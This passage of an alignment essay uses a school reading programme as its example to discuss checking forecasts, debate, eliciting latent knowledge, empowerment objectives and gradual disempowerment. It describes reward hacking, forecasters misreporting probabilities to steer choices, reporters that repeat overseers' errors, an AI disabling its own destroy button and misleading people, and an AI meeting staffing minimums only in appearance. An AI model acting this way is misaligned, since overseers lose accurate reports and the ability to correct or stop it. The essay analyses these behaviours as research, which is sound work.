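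| What the AI might do | Outcome reward | Approval from a fixed overseer | Forecaster retrained on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt the later record | Earns reward | Earns nothing extra unless the overseer mistakes it for a good plan | Can earn reward once the forecaster learns the pattern |
| Use an early step to make a later one score well | Earns reward | Earns nothing extra unless the overseer values the early step | Can earn reward once the forecaster learns the pattern |
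| Mislead the evaluator at evaluation time | Earns nothing extra | Earns reward | Earns reward until honest outcomes expose it |

An AI can exploit an evaluator without trying to mislead anyone. MIRI describes a case at OpenAI in which a reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores learned to mention such creatures, and developers then trained new models on the answers, until several models kept bringing them up. Rewarding outcomes could correct this quirk, because mentioning creatures doesn't make answers more useful.

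Developers can make the compromise safer by protecting the outcome data that train the forecaster. Someone with no stake in the programmes could collect the records and trace a random sample of the missing districts. The developer could also train the forecaster only on programmes the AI did not help choose, although the forecaster would then have less data on the AI's newer ideas. Finally, the overseer could reject any plan whose success seems to depend on how people will measure it, whatever the forecaster predicts, but this works only if the overseer can understand the plan.

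The forecaster also needs outcomes from actions it predicts will fail, because otherwise its errors about them will go uncorrected. If it underrates whole books, a developer would have to try them in some districts anyway, and ask those districts to accept a programme that is worse according to the best available forecast.

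## How can forecasts be checked before the outcome is known?

A developer can find some bad forecasts within hours by checking whether the forecaster's probabilities contradict one another, whether other forecasters disagree, and whether an opponent can find a flaw in the reasoning. But a forecast can pass all these checks and still be wrong, especially if everyone involved makes the same mistake.

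### Probabilities that don't fit together

Suppose an overseer gives a 60% chance that pupils taught with whole books will still read for pleasure at fifteen, a 50% chance that they will be better off at thirty if they do, and a 40% chance that both will happen. These figures can't all be right, because the first two imply a 30% chance of both (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3).

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures such contradictions by how much money a trader could make from them. Suppose the overseer must buy and sell $1 bets at its own odds. A trader sells it a bet on both events for 40 cents, buys a bet on the second event given the first for 50 cents, and buys half a bet on the first event for 30 cents. The overseer refunds the conditional bet if the pupils stop reading.

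| What happens | Bet on both | Conditional bet | Half bet on reading | Trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still reading, better off | −$0.60 | +$0.50 | +$0.20 | $0.10 |
| Still reading, not better off | +$0.40 | −$0.50 | +$0.20 | $0.10 |
| Stopped reading | +$0.40 | $0 | −$0.30 | $0.10 |

The trader makes 10 cents whatever happens. Paleka and colleagues use a more elaborate market in which prices move as the trader buys, but the principle is the same. They tested language models on ten rules of this kind. One rule is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. A model failed if its error was at least as large as the error in giving them 50% and 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed on more than half of the questions.

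They then compared consistency with accuracy on questions that resolved in the summer of 2024. The multiplication rule in our example was the best predictor of accuracy. Models that broke it more had worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For the rule about opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the models that broke it more were, if anything, more accurate.

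Part of the relationship exists because more capable models tend to do better at everything. Error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with Brier scores at 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. Inconsistency across all ten rules correlated more strongly, at 0.62 and 0.49 when Paleka and colleagues measured it by the trader's profit, and at 0.85 and 0.66 when they used a statistical measure. Consistency therefore seems to help predict accuracy beyond what general ability explains, but the sample of models was small and the questions covered only short periods. The researchers also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, which will provide a longer test.

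Making a forecaster consistent doesn't make it accurate. Paleka and colleagues built one that adjusted its probabilities until a trader could no longer profit from them. It became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but its accuracy and its consistency on other rules didn't reliably improve. Our overseer could remove its contradiction by lowering the 40% to 30%, raising the 50% to 67% or raising the 60% to 80%, and logic alone can't determine which change is right. An AI rewarded for consistency could learn to answer 50% to everything, which satisfies several of the rules. It would break the multiplication rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5, which may be one reason that rule is more informative.

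### Asking forecasters to predict each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to reward careful work on questions that nobody can resolve. An organiser divides forecasters with good records into two separate groups. Each forecaster earns more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. A forecaster who expects the other group to research the question carefully can best predict its median by doing the same research. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) recommends the method for long-range scenarios.

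The forecasters could also agree on a lazy answer. Suppose three forecasters must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues show that forecasters no longer gain from giving lazy answers if everyone knows that one forecaster always researches the question carefully, provided they expect careful research to lead everyone to the same number.

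In a test of the method, 1,284 people answered ten questions about outcomes less than four weeks away, such as oil prices and Covid cases. One group could win a prize for forecasting close to the real outcomes, a second for forecasting close to a panel of superforecasters, and a third only by lottery. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. On a second measure, which covered the full range of values each person thought possible, the group rewarded for matching real outcomes did slightly better.

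However, the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on real outcomes. The experiment shows that people work hard to predict experts who are trying to predict the truth, but it didn't test what happens when nobody's reward depends on the truth, as would be true for a question about 2049.

Karger and colleagues' second study comes closer to that situation. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how 13 policies, including two bundles of measures, would change the number of Covid deaths in the United States. The teams ranked the policies for 2020 very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast without any new policy was 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the country reported almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, and the country had reported almost 317,000 by the end of September.

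The teams' agreement on the policies did not reveal that both had underestimated the pandemic. They allowed for a wide range of outcomes, and the ranking of policies could be right even if the totals were too low. Later research supports parts of the ranking, such as the low position of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. But several later studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the most effective single policy.

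Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from using what only they know. Suppose a forecaster learns that a district's teachers are used to teaching with whole books, which raises the chance of success from 60% to 80%. If she thinks the other group doesn't know this and will say 60%, she scores better by saying 60% too. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Fifty copies of one AI would be more likely to all miss it, because they would tend to miss the same facts.

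An error that everyone shares can pass both checks. For example, two groups of AI assistants might both assume that employers in 2049 will want the same skills as employers today. Both groups give whole books a 75% chance of keeping pupils reading, an 80% chance of success if they do, and a 60% chance of both. These forecasts are consistent, because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the groups agree exactly. But if employers' needs change so that the 80% should have been 60%, the correct figure for both is 45%, and neither check would reveal the error.

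### Letting an opponent attack the forecast

In a debate over a forecast, one AI might give the book programme a 60% chance of success and explain why. Its opponent might say 45% and point out that the main study behind the first forecast followed only pupils from wealthy families. An opponent that gains from finding mistakes may expose one that like-minded forecasters would have left unchallenged.

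Debaters need an incentive to state honest probabilities. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano consider an event with a 98% chance of happening. If a dishonest debater says 99.99% and the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to what happened, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. They recommend a logarithmic score instead, which penalises a debater by −ln p, where p is the probability the debater assigned to the result. The average penalty is then about 0.10 for the honest debater and 0.18 for the dishonest one. But the score requires a result, and for a claim about pupils at age thirty, only the judge's opinion can stand in for one during the debate.

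Barnes and Christiano also had people debate physics questions and found a more serious problem, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither knew where the mistake was.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number more than 600 digits long. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater who claims it is prime can pick a dividing point and say there are no factors below it and none above it. The opponent knows that one of these statements is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. A judge might recognise this trick. The physics arguments were harder to distinguish from honest ones, and they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had been studying.

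To support an answer, the debater asserts a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. They then repeat the process with more claims. If the answer is wrong, it is almost certain that at least one of ten such claims is false, but even the debater doesn't know which one.

Suppose an AI argues in 100 steps that a reading programme will improve pupils' adult lives. The argument depends on every step being correct, but one is wrong. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 10% chance of finding the error. The opponent can only say that each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, and a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument.

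Barnes and Christiano thought this limits amplification as well as debate. In their view, people may be able to trust only arguments that are short enough to search or that still hold despite several errors. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

### Putting a probability on every step

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. One AI, the prover, defends an answer. Its opponent, the estimator, only assigns probabilities and no longer has to find the flaw.

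1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover splits the question into subclaims and says whether the estimator's last probability was too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, which together imply a new probability for the original question. The prover earns reward if the old figure differs from the new one in the direction it named, and loses reward if it named the wrong direction.
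4. The prover picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process on it until they reach a question that a person can judge directly. Rewards grow with each round.

In the argument with 100 steps, the estimator can assume that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. It then gives each step a 99% chance of being true, and gives the whole argument no chance of being correct. A prover that can't locate the flaw will probably pick a true step, and the estimator's figure for that step is off by only one percentage point. The prover therefore gains very little by making an argument whose flaw neither of them can find.

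The method's guarantee that an honest prover can win relies on two assumptions. The prover must be able to answer every subclaim that comes up, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims rarely change the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

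| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies support the claim, and the majority decides | 17 | About 4 |
| 50 of 99 studies support the claim, and the majority decides | 1 | 50 |
| 100 steps must all be true | 1 | 100 |

If the only available argument is unstable, the estimator can defeat it even when it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the method then rejects some true answers instead of approving false ones. An overseer using the method would sometimes refuse to reward a good programme.

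Their guarantee also applies only on average over many questions, so a dishonest prover may still win on some of them. The estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so the prover has to split questions into only a few parts at a time. The proof shows that a good estimator needn't use vastly more computation than the prover, but it constructs one using the correct answers. Training would have to find such an estimator without them.

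*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method for the same kinds of problem, with a guarantee for each question. The prover states an answer to every subclaim. The opponent can either show that the argument is too fragile, in which case the prover loses, or pick a subclaim at random for further debate, with the odds set by how much each one matters. Suppose the prover says that 66 of 99 studies support a claim that is false. At least 17 of those 66 must be wrong or misreported, so a random pick has about a one in four chance of landing on one.

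If the argument has three levels like this, the opponent catches the lie about once in 64 attempts. A few hundred repeats would almost certainly expose it, while checking everything would mean judging nearly a million claims. Li and colleagues also proved that no other method can do much better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and getting answers. Fragile arguments will therefore remain a lot of work to check unless someone finds a way around that restriction.

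A forecast that rests on many separate studies could be stable. But a typical argument for whole books claims that the lessons create a reading habit, the habit improves school results, and employers reward those results. If any one of these claims is false, the argument fails. Both methods also treat the person's final judgment as correct. If the last claim is about what employers will want in 2049, that judgment is itself a forecast, and the person may make the same mistake as the debaters.

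### When an AI reports what people would believe

Debate is best suited to knowledge that somebody can justify step by step. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often rightly confident for reasons they can't explain to an outsider. A teacher who has seen hundreds of similar lessons may know that one will fail, and an AI may have learned from its training data which programmes tend to fail. In such cases, the overseer would like the AI simply to report what it expects.

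*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains why forecasts are difficult to check before the outcome is known. In its example, one AI predicts what security cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner chooses actions that lead to good-looking predictions. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. The AI's internal model may include the tampering, but the predicted video looks fine.

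A developer could train another part of the AI, called the reporter, to answer questions about what is really happening. The training examples would be cases where people know the answer. Two very different reporters could pass this training:

- **A direct translator** finds the answer in the AI's own model of the world and puts it into words.
- **A human simulator** works out what a person would believe after seeing the video, and says that.

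A reporter that translates the AI's model and one that simulates a person's opinion give the same answers whenever people are right, which includes every training example with a correct label. They differ only when people would be wrong, which is when the developer needs the reporter. Training could easily produce the simulator, particularly if predicting a person's opinion is easier than translating the AI's model.

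In the earlier example of publishers' pilot studies, the AI expects a 30% chance of success, while the overseer would say 75%. A direct translator reports 30%, and a human simulator reports 75%. Giving the overseer more assistants would make such disagreements less common, but the simulator would still repeat any errors the overseer makes.

ARC offered prizes for proposed solutions, and *ELK prize results* describes one of the ideas. A simulator's answers depend only on what a person can see, so a developer could reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict, or whose answers change more when the AI's internal state changes. *ELK prize results* also gives a counterexample. The simulator could choose at random among all the situations that fit the video, using the AI's internal state as its source of randomness, which would make its answers more varied but no more truthful.

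Researchers have since tested narrower versions of the problem, including the tampering detectors described earlier, which had mixed results.

Short-range forecasts help somewhat, because a reporter that gives 75% when the AI expects 30% will soon have a poor record. A developer could keep the reporters with good records and hope that they also report the AI's real expectations about distant events. But a reporter could also earn a good record by reporting the AI's real expectation only on questions that will be settled soon, and giving the overseer's likely opinion on the rest.

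### Forecasts that decide what happens

An overseer's forecast describes the future, but it also helps determine which programme a district buys. This creates problems that would remain even if the outcomes were available immediately.

One problem is that forecasters can mistake correlation for effect, as in the earlier example of wealthy and poor districts. A forecaster may expect more deaths under a mask mandate, for instance, because governments tend to impose mandates when many people are dying. Karger and colleagues recommend asking instead what would happen if the government imposed the mandate immediately and everything else stayed the same. For the reading programmes, the overseer should ask what would happen if this district started using whole books tomorrow. The answer is still as hard to check, even with the clearer wording.

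Another problem is that nobody observes the outcome of a rejected option. This matters in a decision market, where traders bet on how each option would turn out. The organiser uses the prices to choose one option and refunds the bets on the others. A trader who cares only about their score can exploit the refunds by steering the choice.

Suppose a forecaster believes that whole books have a 60% chance of success and daily copying exercises have a 10% chance. The district will buy the programme with the higher forecast and give the forecaster a Brier score for that programme alone. An honest forecaster can expect a score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the books. But if the forecaster says that books have only a 5% chance, the district buys the copying exercises. The expected score is then 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which is better because the exercises' failure is easier to predict. The district never finds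 out that the forecast for books was false, because it doesn't try them.

This incentive can add to measurability bias. A forecaster scored this way benefits when people choose the option whose result is easiest to predict, and a programme's effect on this year's test scores is usually easier to predict than its effect on adult life.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm analysed this weakness in 2010, and Yiling Chen and colleagues later showed how random choice can remove it. The district would usually buy the programme with the higher forecast but would sometimes choose the other by lottery. It would then divide the score for the chosen programme's forecast by the chance that programme had of being chosen.

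If the district follows the higher forecast 90% of the time, the other programme is scored only a tenth of the time, but its score is multiplied by ten. On average, each programme contributes its full score, whichever one the forecaster tries to promote. Honest forecasts now have an expected total of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. Saying 5% for the books raises their part to 0.54 and the total to 0.63. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster no longer gains by lying. A lottery also makes the choice independent of the district's circumstances, which helps to separate cause from correlation.

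The drawback is that the district sometimes buys a programme it expects to fail. In this example, it buys the copying exercises in one of every ten decisions, which leads to one extra failure in every twenty decisions. It could cut this to one in two hundred by using the lottery's choice only 1% of the time, but each of those rare scores would then be weighted a hundredfold, making the training signal very noisy. The district must also follow the lottery when it picks the worse programme, or the forecaster will learn that honesty about rejected options doesn't matter.

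A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose teachers stop trying when they hear that a programme has a 10% chance of success, and it then succeeds 10% of the time. If they hear 70%, they work hard and it succeeds 70% of the time. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so a record of accuracy can't show which one the overseer should have made. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy would prefer the 10% forecast, because its expected Brier score is 0.09 compared with 0.21 (lower is better).

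A developer can reduce this effect by not showing the teachers the forecast, which is possible when the forecast is used only to set an AI's reward. But the teachers will still learn which programme the AI recommended, and they may take the recommendation as a sign that the programme will work.

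## Can the overseer judge whether mistakes will stay correctable?

An overseer can judge this to some extent. One who can't tell whether a programme of reading whole books will improve pupils' lives at thirty may still be able to tell whether the district could drop it next year, and whether anyone would be checking on the pupils in the meantime. Some researchers therefore want overseers to judge whether people will remain safe, informed and able to change course, instead of judging the final outcome. This takes less forecasting, but it works badly for harm that stays hidden until it is too late to act.

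### What it is worth to be able to stop

Suppose a district can buy a completely new curriculum on a contract it can't cancel. The curriculum is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to the pupils, an average of 1. The district could instead buy a smaller programme that it can stop at any time. This programme is equally likely to succeed, which is worth +6, or to fail and be stopped early, which is worth −1, an average of 2.5. The smaller programme is the better choice even though its best result is worse.

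In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed a similar choice: whether to develop a natural area when people will later learn more about the value of preserving it. Developing it now gives up the chance to use that knowledge, so the expected benefit has to be higher to justify going ahead, even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk. Economists call the value of keeping that chance "option value".

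The smaller programme keeps its advantage only if somebody notices a failure in time. Let d be the chance of that, and suppose a failure that nobody notices costs 8 points, as much as the failed curriculum. The average value is then

0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × [d + 8(1 − d)] = 3.5d − 1

If d is 57%, the smaller programme is no better than the irreversible curriculum. If d is below 29%, the district would do better to keep its current lessons.

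Teachers can see within a year that pupils are falling behind, so d may be high for that kind of failure. But d is close to zero for a dislike of reading that does no damage until pupils have careers. When the district does notice a failure, it can often change the lessons only for younger children, so a mistake that it can correct may still be permanent for the first pupils.

### Leaving distant judgments to future people

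In the appendices to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano and colleagues build an AI's whole goal on this idea. They hope that if AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people today can leave the hardest questions about what they want to their future selves. Their rough proposal works like this:

1. The AI considers several actions and predicts the future that would follow from each.
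2. A person today compares the people she might become in those futures, perhaps 24 hours from now, and picks the one she would most like to leave decisions to. She looks at what has happened to them, such as whether they have eaten, and doesn't try to work out long-run consequences.
3. The AI predicts whom that person would pick next, and repeats this many times.
4. The AI takes the action that it expects the last person in the chain to like most.

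A school official who used this method would only have to choose successors who were well placed to choose their own successors, without having to evaluate a pupil's life at thirty.

These successors don't exist yet, so every link after the first is a prediction. Christiano and colleagues argue that an AI needs to know very little about the opinions of distant successors, because almost whatever those people come to want, they will be unhappy if they have lost the power to pursue it. The AI can keep people safe, gather resources useful for many purposes, and wait for instructions.

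The argument assumes that keeping people safe and fairly happy is compatible with gathering those resources. It also assumes that people will be content with AI systems that mostly stick to the basics until humans have worked out what is good. That condition is hard to meet in a school, where children have to be taught something in the meantime. Finally, the AI and the people in the chain must reason competently, and the AI must answer questions about its predictions honestly. Developers don't yet know how to ensure this honesty.

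Small errors could also build up along the chain. If each handover has a 1% chance of going wrong, only about 37% of chains get through a hundred handovers without an error. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already live with this risk, because what they do today affects who they will be tomorrow. That is a fair answer if AI leaves the chance of error at each step unchanged, but AI could raise that chance by changing people's surroundings faster than they can adapt.

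### Waiting without falling behind

Postponing decisions is safe only if people still have influence when they make them. Christiano's 2019 case for this uses an argument from game theory. In symmetrical games where an extra move can never hurt, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any move and then use the same strategy.

Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that whatever plan an AI with other goals might use to gain long-run influence, people with an equally capable AI on their side could use a similar one. If so, people who start with most of the resources should keep roughly that share, and they lose little by deciding later how to use it.

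People might fail to use the plan, however. They may care less about the distant future than their competitors do, or give resources to a badly aligned AI because doing so seemed wise at the time. An AI that defers to its user's mistakes may also lose to a rival that defers to nobody. Christiano proposes that the AI should serve the preferences its user would have on reflection, which would include building up resources that the user still controls. This lets the AI follow plans that the user could never have thought of. But such an AI might also conclude, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection prefer not to switch it off, and then the overseer could no longer count on being able to stop it.

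### Rewarding an AI for people's options

To train an AI to keep people's options open, a developer needs a number to reward. Many researchers use empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions affect what happens next. Someone with four buttons has two bits of empowerment if each button leads to a different result, and none if all four lead to the same result.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure power by the goals a person could reach, whatever that person actually wants. Their formula is

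power = log₂ Σ C(g)²

where C(g) is the chance that the person would reach goal g if they tried, reduced somewhat for delay, and the sum covers all possible goals. (The exponent can be any number above 1, but they favour 2.) Four goals that a person is certain to reach give two bits. Four goals with a 50% chance each count for no more than a single certain one, because reliable options are worth more than doubtful ones. The full objective adds up power across people and over time, with extra weight on those who have least.

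Heitzig and Potham worked out what an AI with this objective would do in several simplified situations. It would often ask for confirmation before an irreversible act. If people give the wrong order 10% of the time and each step of delay counts as a 1% loss, asking once raises the delay-adjusted chance that they get what they want from 0.89 to 0.96, and asking a second time lowers it slightly.

Other predictions are less reassuring. The AI would usually let people pause it, but it would disable a button that destroys it, because destroying it would permanently take away the power people get from its help. It might also mislead people about one another if the truth would make their goals harder to reach. Both behaviours follow from an objective designed to protect human power, but an overseer who wants mistakes to stay correctable could hardly accept either. Heitzig and Potham expect their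 formula to miss some aspects of power, so they recommend that the AI not maximise it too hard.

Language models have so far learned a much simpler version. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained coding assistants to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. For each training example, a language model estimated how likely the rest of a partly written program was. The assistant learned to suggest the longest stretch of that text whose probability stayed above a threshold, about 80% in simulated tests and 6% in a study with people.

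In the simulated tests, another language model played the programmer on 554 problems. Its success rate was on average 192% higher with the new assistants than with assistants trained on the same programs without this stopping rule. Eighteen people then tried one of the new assistants and an ordinary one.

| Measure | Trained to empower | Ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
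| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The assistant left more decisions to people, and they liked it, but the experiment gives little evidence about whether mistakes stay correctable. The theory behind the method covers only the programmer's next action, and a predictable line of code can still be hard to undo later. A language model also wrote the programs in the training data, and all the tasks were short competition problems.

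Giving one person more options can leave someone else with fewer. For example, a manager's scheduling assistant might keep her calendar flexible by reserving all the meeting rooms. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to increase a user's empowerment in small grid worlds, where it could move boxes out of the user's way, and measured the effect on a bystander. In 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the set-up, the bystander had less empowerment than with a reference assistant. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm, and the rate depended heavily on the assistant's objective, so a developer could reduce the problem by including bystanders' empowerment in that objective. For a reading programme, the developer would have to decide how to weigh the district's freedom to change its mind against the options of pupils,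 parents and teachers.

### Losing control in small steps

Every step can look reversible while people slowly lose the ability to reverse anything. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen to a whole society without any AI seizing power. As AI replaces human work and thinking, people lose some of the control they exercise through voting and choosing what to buy. They also lose the less visible influence they have because economies and governments need their participation to function.

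The same could happen in a district that lets an AI choose its reading programmes, then stops replacing the staff who evaluated them, and later drops a survey that nobody reads. Suppose the chance of noticing a failed programme starts at 90% and each step cuts it by 5% of its current value. An overseer who judges each step separately sees a small loss and a real saving, and approves it. After nine steps the chance is below 57%, and the programme the district can stop no longer has an advantage over the one it can't.

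Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the decline worse but none that slows it. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, as they have over earlier technologies. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline is inevitable. It reassures an overseer less, because the resistance has to come while it can still work, and Jedlička lists lock-in among the forces that will shape the outcome.

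The overseer could judge the whole sequence of steps as well as each step. It could set a minimum in advance, such as a number of staff able to evaluate programmes without AI, and reject any proposal that would take the district below it. An AI in training would then have a reason to keep enough staff to appear to meet the minimum while their skills faded, because counting staff is much easier than measuring their ability to judge a reading programme.

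### When somebody influences the future judges

A plan that relies on future people's judgment gives an AI a reason to shape that judgment. Christiano and colleagues imagine a clever advertiser who wants a world full of paperclips. You watch a ten-second advert, and five years later you decide that making paperclips is a fine way to spend your life, without ever being able to see that anything went wrong.

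Their suggested defence doesn't require anyone to detect the manipulation. Suppose a hundred adverts look equally harmless to you today and only one leads to paperclips. If the AI has to satisfy the average of the hundred people you might become, the paperclip plan gets only 1% approval, so the AI gains almost nothing by picking that advert. They also propose having people from one possible future judge a different one, so that an AI can't score well by making the inhabitants of a bad future easy to please.

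The averaging can go wrong when good judgment depends on unusual conditions. Most possible mixtures of air would slowly damage people's minds, so an average over all of them would favour the conclusions of damaged minds. Christiano and colleagues would therefore give more weight to conditions similar to the ones people are used to. They present the whole approach as a best guess, and it requires an AI that can predict what people would have thought in circumstances that never occurred.

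Education makes the problem even harder because it is meant to change how people think. Adults who grew up reading whole books may value reading partly because the programme taught them to, while those who grew up with drills may not miss it. Asking each group to judge the other's life would stop either from approving its own upbringing, but wouldn't settle which group was right.

### How much forecasting is left

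The smaller programme keeps options open, but if it works, pupils gain 6 points when they could have gained 10. Waiting also has a drawback, because a district that kept its present lessons until the first results at age thirty arrived would teach 23 more year groups without knowing whether it had a better choice.

The overseer therefore still needs a forecast, but often only a rough one. Suppose both programmes are equally likely to succeed, and the district can also keep its present lessons, which are worth 0. The table shows when the programme the district can stop is the best of the three options.

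| Chance of noticing a failure in time | Forecasts of success for which the stoppable programme is best |
|---|---|
| 100% | 14% to 64% |
| 75% | 31% to 57% |
| 50% | 43% to 47% |
| Under 46% | None |

If the district is sure to notice a failure, an overseer who thinks the chance of success is between 20% and 60% knows enough to choose. This is much easier than accurately predicting pupils' adult lives, but most of that advantage disappears if the district has only a 50% chance of noticing.

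A district can check some of the remaining forecasts. It could switch a few schools back to the old lessons and record how long that takes, which would show whether teachers still know how to teach them and whether the schools still have the old books. It could also give its evaluators results from programmes already known to have failed and count how many they catch. Both tests would produce results within a year, so an overseer could build a track record by predicting them.

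But the known failures would all be ones that somebody eventually noticed, so the evaluators' score would probably be too high. For harm that first appears in adult life, the overseer would have to predict which early signs will precede it and whether anybody will be looking for them.
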